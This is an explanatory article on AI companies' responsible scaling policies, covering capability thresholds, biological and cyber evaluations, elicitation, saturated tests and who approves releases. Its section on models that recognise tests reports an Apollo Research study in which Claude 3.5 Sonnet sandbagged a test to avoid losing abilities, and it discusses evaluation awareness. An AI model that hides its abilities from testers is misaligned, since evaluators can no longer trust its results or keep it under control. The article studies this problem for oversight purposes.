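# Responsible scaling policies: capability thresholds, outside evaluators, enforcement and the pressure of launch schedules

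## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy is a rule that an AI company writes for itself and publishes. Under the policy, if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable than any before them, whether by training bigger models or by giving existing ones better tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (the RSP). OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

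Responsible scaling policies take an if-then form because nobody can say in advance which model will first be able to help a terrorist build a weapon. Heavy precautions on every model would be costly and mostly pointless, and waiting for an attack would be too late. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that set out the idea, argues that people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it too early to worry can accept the same rule, under which development continues unless the dangerous ability appears. METR stresses that the tests have to be accurate enough for this to hold.

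### From threat to release decision

A full policy takes a company through six steps. Take an invented company, Fenwick, which has just trained a new model.

Fenwick starts with a threat, a specific account of who could do what harm with the model's help. It worries that extortionists who can program a little, but know nothing about industrial machinery, will use the model to break into the control systems of town water plants. The threats real companies most often address are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Automated research can be dangerous even without a criminal, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring new abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

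Next comes the threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes real. Fenwick sets it at the point where the model can guide a person with ordinary programming skill through a working break-in at a typical water plant. Most real thresholds are also written descriptions rather than scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. Deciding how much help is significant takes judgment. xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are quicker to read. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or set off the alarm too early.

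Then Fenwick runs the test. It builds working copies of twenty plants' control networks and lets the model attack each of them ten times. It uses a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and gives it the software a real attacker would have. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a company that does it badly gets a falsely reassuring result. If the model breaks into none of the networks, Fenwick has ruled out the ability only if it has good reason to think that nobody else could get more out of the same model.

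The model gets into six of the twenty, and in two of those six a Fenwick engineer has to correct a mistake. This result does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns a person of ordinary skill at a typical plant, and the test involves neither. Somebody at Fenwick has to make a determination, which is a formal judgment about whether the model has crossed it.

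Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is the weakest part of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of its own policy and found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models clearly came close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. In those cases it put the stronger safeguards in place anyway, and Fenwick does the same.

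Fenwick chose its safeguards when it wrote the policy. A filter blocks users' requests about attacking industrial controls, with exemptions for water engineers whose identity the company has checked. The company also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter. In its own example, which was about bioweapons, METR recommended a different response to the failure of each safeguard. If a company cannot stop users from getting dangerous help, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot keep thieves out, it should secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with the same dangerous ability until its security is good enough.

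The release decision comes last. Fenwick can release the model with the filter on, offer it only to customers it has vetted, hold it back until the filter works, or stop training it. A company's obligations may depend on how high the threshold is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

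That higher rule first applied in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Not every company has written down all six steps. All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 included safeguards for deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds. Eight gave conditions for halting a model's development, and seven included a commitment to elicit the model's full abilities in testing. The policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so it is hard to find the condition that would trigger the rule in them.

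### Origin and spread

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR consulted several parties while developing the proposal. Anthropic published first, on September 19, 2023, and its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR's essay followed a week later. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures.

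METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Google DeepMind published its framework before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2024). At that summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. Four more have signed since.

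Not every signatory has published a policy. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The most recent count, from March 2026, was also twelve. It appears in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

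The three oldest policies have all changed. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) published a third version of its framework and added a new kind of capability level to it in April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, in August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

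| Company | Policy and version | Name for a threshold | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability threshold | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), under revision in August 2026 | High and Critical capability | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
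| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Level; Tracked Capability Level | As of version 3.0: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |

"Misaligned" and "misalignment" in the table refer to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

### What the authors hoped for

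Safeguards take engineers away from products and need work from many parts of a company. Anthropic wanted the RSP to settle in advance that this work would be done, so the policy made safeguards a condition of training and launching new models. Anthropic called this a forcing function, and by its own account it worked at least once. To meet its standard against chemical and biological misuse, the company developed classifiers that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and it switched on the full set of protections in May 2025. Although Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can know what it would have built without one, its claim identifies a specific safeguard and the written requirement it was built to meet.

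Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy the policy and then compete to have better safeguards. Other companies did copy it, which outsiders can confirm by reading the documents. Competition over quality is harder to see, because a quarter of the policies have no thresholds.

METR saw the policies as practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests and procedures quickly, and lawmakers could later draw on what worked and on the people who knew how to do it. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it edited its essay a month after publication because readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute for law. Its hope that regulation would build on the policies has largely come true, as California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks of this general kind.

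Anthropic had expected the crossing of a threshold to serve as a public warning, with evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. This did not happen because the evidence was inconclusive. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also already available by the time such a study ends. Governments have little reason to act when a company can tell them only that it is no longer sure the risk is low.

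METR also foresaw an objection that has become more serious with time, which is that the policies might increase the danger if careful companies slow down and careless ones do not. It therefore proposed that, in some scenarios, a company might keep scaling if it judged its rivals' progress to be unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping it. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Anthropic gave the same worry about rivals as its main reason when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause.

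If crossing a threshold means very expensive safeguards or a halt, the company has a motive not to declare that it has crossed. Williams and Freund point out this further difficulty, which Anthropic also had in mind. The forcing function then puts pressure on the company's judgment of whether it has crossed the threshold, as well as on its safeguards, and a stricter rule increases that pressure.

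The rewritten policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its first policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a term that is common in documents from before 2026 and has changed its meaning twice. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. At first, each level was a class of model. In Anthropic's 2023 summary, ASL-1 models posed no meaningful catastrophic risk; a chess program was one example. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave users nothing beyond what a search engine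 could, and Anthropic placed the Claude of that time at this level. ASL-3 models would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later and promised to write the safety measures for ASL-4 before any model reached ASL-3.

A single scale of levels works badly when a model is dangerous in one field and harmless in another, so in October 2024 Anthropic redefined a level as a set of safeguards and moved the description of dangerous abilities into separate capability thresholds. Since then, it has been strictly correct to say that a model runs "under ASL-3 protections", but not that it *is* ASL-3. Thresholds and safeguards have similar numbers, which can be confusing. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), CBRN-3 is the threshold at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain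 and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that goes with that threshold.

Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has used the term only for protections it already maintains. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. This gives the company more room to adapt but leaves outsiders with fewer specific requirements to check against.

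### Outside evaluators and the open questions

Fenwick wrote its own threshold, ran its own test, judged the result and stood to profit from the release. Real companies are in the same position, which is why outside evaluators matter. METR, which proposed the policies, also tests how well models carry out long tasks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for risks to national security and public safety. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who build and use them.

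Whether a policy restrains the company that wrote it depends on who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, how much time and access to the model the testers get, and what happens if the company does not follow the policy.

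## How a company tests whether a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold describes what someone could do with a model's help, but a test only produces a score on a set of tasks. The company has to infer from that score whether the model has crossed the threshold, and each step of the inference can be wrong.

### From a threat model to a determination

Companies start by setting out the threat in a threat model. Testers focus on the obstacles that stop attackers today, because a model adds danger mainly by removing them. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, might be unable to obtain the starting material or work out why an experiment had failed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, adopted in May 2025, called for a compelling case that the company had found the most likely and most damaging threat models and had left no other serious one untested.

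The threshold then sets a level of help and a baseline to compare it with. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had only the online resources of 2023. Both groups had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. Keeping the baseline at 2023 matters because each new model adds only a little to what earlier ones offered. If the baseline moved forward every year, the total help available could grow very large without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

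Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. The cheapest are written questions about dangerous biology, which software can mark in minutes. In longer tasks, the model has to find the fault in a laboratory procedure or design a genetic sequence. Specialists may also spend days questioning the model and judging how useful its answers would be. The most expensive method is an uplift trial, in which people attempt the same task with and without the model. The difference between their results is the uplift.

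A score means little until the company compares it with something, such as an expert's score or a mark it chose beforehand. RSP 2.2 also told testers to explain each result and to check that a failure came from the model rather than a badly built test. The company then wrote a case that included its results and a forecast of how much they might improve before the next round, and used it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

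### The biological and chemical thresholds compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Google DeepMind had a single threshold in version 3.0 of its framework, which it amended in April 2026.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons |
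| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High: compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives meaningful extra help that lets novices with basic relevant training create known threats | Critical: the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | None |

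Google DeepMind's threshold, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, is based on expected harm, so a model that helps many people slightly could count as much as one that helps a few people a great deal. OpenAI's lower threshold depends on whether a novice can create the weapon.

Anthropic explains its higher threshold in unusual detail. It considers a team of attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets them do, from the design of a weapon to its release, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. This definition is clearer than "significantly help" but harder to test, because those specialists are the people best able to judge whether a model can replace them.

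### What starts an evaluation

Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic first checked quickly whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model could qualify through a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method. It could also qualify if six months had passed, during which better prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had the power to order a full evaluation at any time.

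The compute trigger depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose Fenwick, the invented company with the water-plant test, trains its next model with twice as much computing power as the last, using a method that is twice as efficient. Effective compute rises fourfold, and a full evaluation is due. If the method were only 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute would rise threefold and Fenwick could wait. A company has to infer the efficiency gain from how much better the new model performs on relevant tasks, because it can't measure the gain directly. Anthropic described this as an open research question.

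Anthropic estimated that the computing power used in frontier training grew about 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, and that efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year. Together, these rates amount to nearly twelvefold growth a year in effective compute, so a fourfold increase would take a little under seven months. The two triggers would therefore have required tests about equally often. Anthropic had earlier tested every three months, but dropped that schedule because teams were spending their time running evaluations instead of improving them. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

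The current RSP has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and it must separately analyse any model it releases that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The 30-day rule does not cover biological and chemical weapons, presumably because the attackers are outsiders who cannot use an unreleased model, although they could still steal one.

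OpenAI's framework covers frontier models that the company plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. Under both companies' current wording, someone has to judge whether an advance is big enough to require testing. The earlier trigger, a fixed multiple, was crude but didn't require that judgment.

### The safety buffer

A company that tests at intervals needs to know that a model that passes one test will not cross the threshold before the next. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for this reason. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. Anthropic would test again after a fourfold increase at most, so a model that only just passed would still be at least a 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) away at the next test.

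Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. To set one, a company has to know how a sixfold increase in compute will affect a particular skill, such as troubleshooting a virus culture, and skills do not all improve at the same rate. Better prompting or a new tool may also raise the model's performance without extra training.

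Instead of the number, Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts and a safety margin large enough to cover improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a stolen or fine-tuned model. It also used easier tasks as an early warning. For example, it could rule out automated research by showing that a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind similarly sets an "alert threshold" below the real one.

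### Ruling out and ruling in

A company can rule out a capability only by showing that the model lacks it, and can rule it in only by showing that the model has it. For many models the company can show neither, and a policy's strictness depends largely on how the company must treat those models.

It is hard to rule out a dangerous capability, even when the model fails every test. Suppose Fenwick's model had failed all 200 of its attempts to break into the copied water-plant networks. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) of getting in at least once. To rule out the capability, Fenwick needs either many more attempts or some understanding of why the model fails. If the model fails because it cannot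 read the control protocol, for example, repeated attempts will not help the attacker.

RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The policy said there might be "a substantial period" in which Anthropic could show neither this nor that the model was close to the threshold. The current RSP has no such automatic rule. Instead, Anthropic must state in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

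In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, it announced that Astra had met the threshold. A company can confirm a dangerous capability in cybersecurity because a tester can watch a model find and exploit a real flaw. In biology, a company may remain unable to rule the capability in or out, because no one can safely demonstrate that a model has helped a beginner start an epidemic.

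### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The first important case involved biological weapons, which were the main initial concern because of the harm they could do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them on any model. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary, because the model's improving scores meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

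Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which Anthropic described in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had either Opus 4 or the smaller Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten members, and graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

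| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat modelling had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just under the lower figure. But with such small groups the ratio is very uncertain. At the extremes of the ranges in the table, it could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), so Anthropic was right not to treat the result as a pass.

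The trial also measured only planning. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests show that an amateur could develop a weapon. Laboratory work depends on skills that writing a plan does not test, like keeping cells alive or noticing contamination.

Hong and colleagues tested those skills directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of participants who could use AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated an overall uplift of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models of Opus 4's generation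 therefore probably helped less in the laboratory than on written tasks, though the result does not rule out considerable help and does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

Anthropic's 2025 decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 followed its policy, which required them whenever the company could not rule out the danger. It kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stronger ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, but exempts some users it has vetted by hand. It also pays people who report a general way around the classifiers, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for such methods.

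Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### The biological assessment of August 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped asking whether its best models could help beginners with known weapons. In April it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, according to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*. The model's specific advice could save even experts a good deal of time. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic treated its models as having this ability. It rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

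The 2025 assessment covered one model and led to one decision, whether to switch on stronger safeguards. The August assessment covers a range of models and rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so the safeguards are part of the evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a gap in these safeguards that Anthropic had disclosed in the report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the chats of contractors working for the company. Contractors are a smaller group than the general public and better known to the company, but a low rating that depends on filters is less reliable when the filters don't cover everyone.

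The open question in August was whether any model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

That last admission matters because the novel-weapons threshold had recently changed. Until May 26, 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, as did the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic then changed the test to whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a rare expert. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi (2026) also treats the change as a narrowing. On a plain reading, a model that significantly uplifts well-resourced attackers meets the old wording or comes close, but it can still fall short of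 the new one. Anthropic made the change to track the threat it worries about more closely, and there is a case for that, since a team that still needs a world-class specialist may never finish its weapon. Even so, "below the threshold" was a weaker reassurance in August than it would have been in April.

### Weak elicitation

Testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether poor elicitation produced it. RSP 2.2 required Anthropic's testers to assume that attackers could get past the safeguards or steal the weights. They therefore had to test versions not trained to refuse, as Fenwick did, and to consider what an attacker could gain from expert prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). The first RSP had called for using 1% of the training compute on elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to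 match the effort of a realistic attacker, which is closer to the aim but harder to check.

Changing only the scaffolding can double a model's score. Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that the model made a piece of specialised code run 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, more than twice the improvement it achieved with the standard one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, so the model would have appeared to fall short of that mark if Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold.

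The problem also affects biology. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that its later model Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. One of the few automated tests, introduced by Anthropic in May 2026, asked the model to design RNA sequences. MCNAIR raised the possibility that the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability on this kind of automated test. The company has less reason to question a low score than a high one, because it needs a low score to rule the threat out, and short testing periods make the problem worse.

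### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.6 solved roughly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given thirty attempts at each, so a model twice as good at hacking would get the same result.

Saturation makes it especially hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies built many of their tests to be easier than the real threat, so that failing them would be reassuring. If a model passes them all, the company cannot call the risk either low or high, as happened to Anthropic in biology. By August 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with Model 2, a stronger model that it used internally and did not plan to release. In a passage that Axios quotes, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests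 "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Harder tests would help, but they take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. Testing whether a model can replace a leading weapons scientist also requires people who know what such a scientist would do. Much of what they know is too dangerous to publish, which limits how thoroughly outsiders can check the test.

### Models that recognise a test

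A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. In capability testing, the danger is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) demonstrated this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model discovered that scoring too well on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers had planted that information, so the result shows that a model can hide an ability if it has a reason to, but not how often a model would do this unprompted.

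Models are also fairly good at spotting tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Among the limitations of its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed the possibility that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

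A model can also make the opposite mistake. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real environment for a simulation, a case that appears in a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents. The office asks which models and types of test the review covered, and whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no other incidents. The count covers incidents that people noticed afterwards, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model suspects a test and adjusts its answers without saying so.

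Concealment by the model is the hardest measurement problem to fix from the outside. Testers can improve elicitation with more attempts and better tools, and they can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but a model that is hiding what it can do may produce the same false result either way. Testers can also look for signs of concealment in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, though their conclusion then depends on how well they can interpret that evidence.

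### Judgment in place of pass marks

As tests have become less useful, companies have come to rely more on people's opinions. Anthropic said it dropped preset tests in 2024 partly because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Since it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, as hugobowne explains in *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations.

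Some of that judgment comes from staff surveys. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought it could. People who work with a model every day notice failures that benchmarks don't test for, such as losing track of a project's purpose. But the sample was small, and the respondents work for the company whose release depends on the answer. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the Risk Report of February 2026, METR found problems with both Anthropic's staff survey and its saturated tests, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion.

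Trend lines are another substitute. Anthropic supported its view that Mythos 5 was not close to automating research partly by noting that the model's capabilities were on the expected trend. Trend lines are good at revealing sudden jumps, and they can combine many tests, so the saturation of one matters less. But they are poor evidence that a model is below a threshold. If the line keeps rising, it will eventually cross the threshold, and the model that crosses can be exactly on trend.

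For novel weapons, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. MCNAIR found that the judgment on Mythos 5.1 relied on labour-intensive tests and very few experts. Those experts can recognise a bad idea that an automated marker would reward, but with so few of them, replacing one or two might change the result. Anthropic's August report also includes a section where Claude reviews the company's assessment of sabotage risk. This may catch errors of reasoning, but it is not independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

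Judgment lets a company respond to what it sees. A rigid pass mark of 2.8 would have cleared Opus 4 in 2025, since its result was 2.53, and Anthropic's more cautious decision was better. But the same freedom would let a less careful company explain away a result of 2.9. If a company publishes a pass mark before testing, outsiders can at least see when it makes an exception. Anthropic could regain some of that transparency without returning to fixed scores by stating in advance how many experts it will ask about a new model, what it will ask them, and which answers would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

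## Who inside the company decides on safeguards and release

It matters who decides when a determination depends more on judgment than on a test score. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee make the final decision, and at OpenAI, the leadership does. Other people write the analysis, criticise it or receive a copy, but few of them can stop a release.

### How Anthropic reaches a decision

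Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) builds the process around the Risk Report. Staff who specialise in the relevant threats assess the models and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters can choose whether to revise the report in response, but the comments go to the decision-makers along with it, so they can see objections that the final text leaves out.

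The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects the company's plans to develop and deploy models. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also approves decisions about individual models, checks major contracts against the policy and settles questions about what the policy means, which is necessary because so much of its wording calls for interpretation. But the officer is a member of staff and presumably works under the chief executive, which makes it harder to refuse a launch that the chief executive wants.

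After approving the report, the two of them promptly send it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. This is a small step back from the previous policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which required them to share a decision to deploy before acting on it. They now only have to share it promptly, so the Board and the Trust are no longer guaranteed a chance to object before a release.

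The RSP doesn't ordinarily give the Board or the Trust a veto. The Board still has the usual powers of a company board, and the Trust can ask for an external review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

A larger group inside the company sees the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. Until July 2026, all of them were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate in a fast-growing company. The smaller group probably still includes people who ran the tests and would notice if the report described those tests incorrectly.

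### When Anthropic must analyse a new model

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers the company's models as they stood on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. The Next Web noted that the August report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so a model released on July 16 might not appear in a Risk Report for seven months.

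To fill this gap, the RSP requires separate analyses of some models:

| Situation | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | When it releases the model |
| It judges that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of making that judgment |
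| It releases any other model | No separate analysis under the RSP | The next Risk Report covers the model |

The comparison is always with models that Anthropic has already analysed. Anthropic therefore can't avoid an analysis by improving its models in many small steps, because an unanalysed model doesn't become the baseline for the next one. The earlier analysis can be in a system card, the document of test results released with a particular model. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out between Risk Reports, and its system card of November 9, 2026 includes a judgment on the automated research threshold. Anthropic did not think the model had met it, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

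The 30-day limit for internal models is looser than it sounds, because it starts when the company concludes that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when the model is first used. Suppose Fenwick follows the same rule. Its engineers start using a new model on March 10, and the company reaches that conclusion on April 20. Its analysis is due on May 20, 71 days after the engineers started. If Fenwick took longer to reach its conclusion, the deadline would be later too.

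Anthropic has limited this freedom in two ways. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it judges the extra risk to be small. In each report, the company must also review the decisions it has made since the previous report to use the riskiest models internally, explain how it made them and consider whether they still look reasonable. People may decide more carefully if they know that colleagues will read this account, but by the time colleagues read it, the model will have been in use for months.

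The policy sets out the steps of drafting, criticism, approval and notification only for Risk Reports. For a release between reports, it relies on the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions. Anthropic may well follow the full procedure anyway, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### Whether the policy can stop a release

Version 2.2 required stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic could not place safely below a threshold. If those safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or handing certain subjects to a weaker model. If those measures also fell short, Anthropic had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security against theft. It also had to pause the training of any model at least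 as capable until its security met the required standard.

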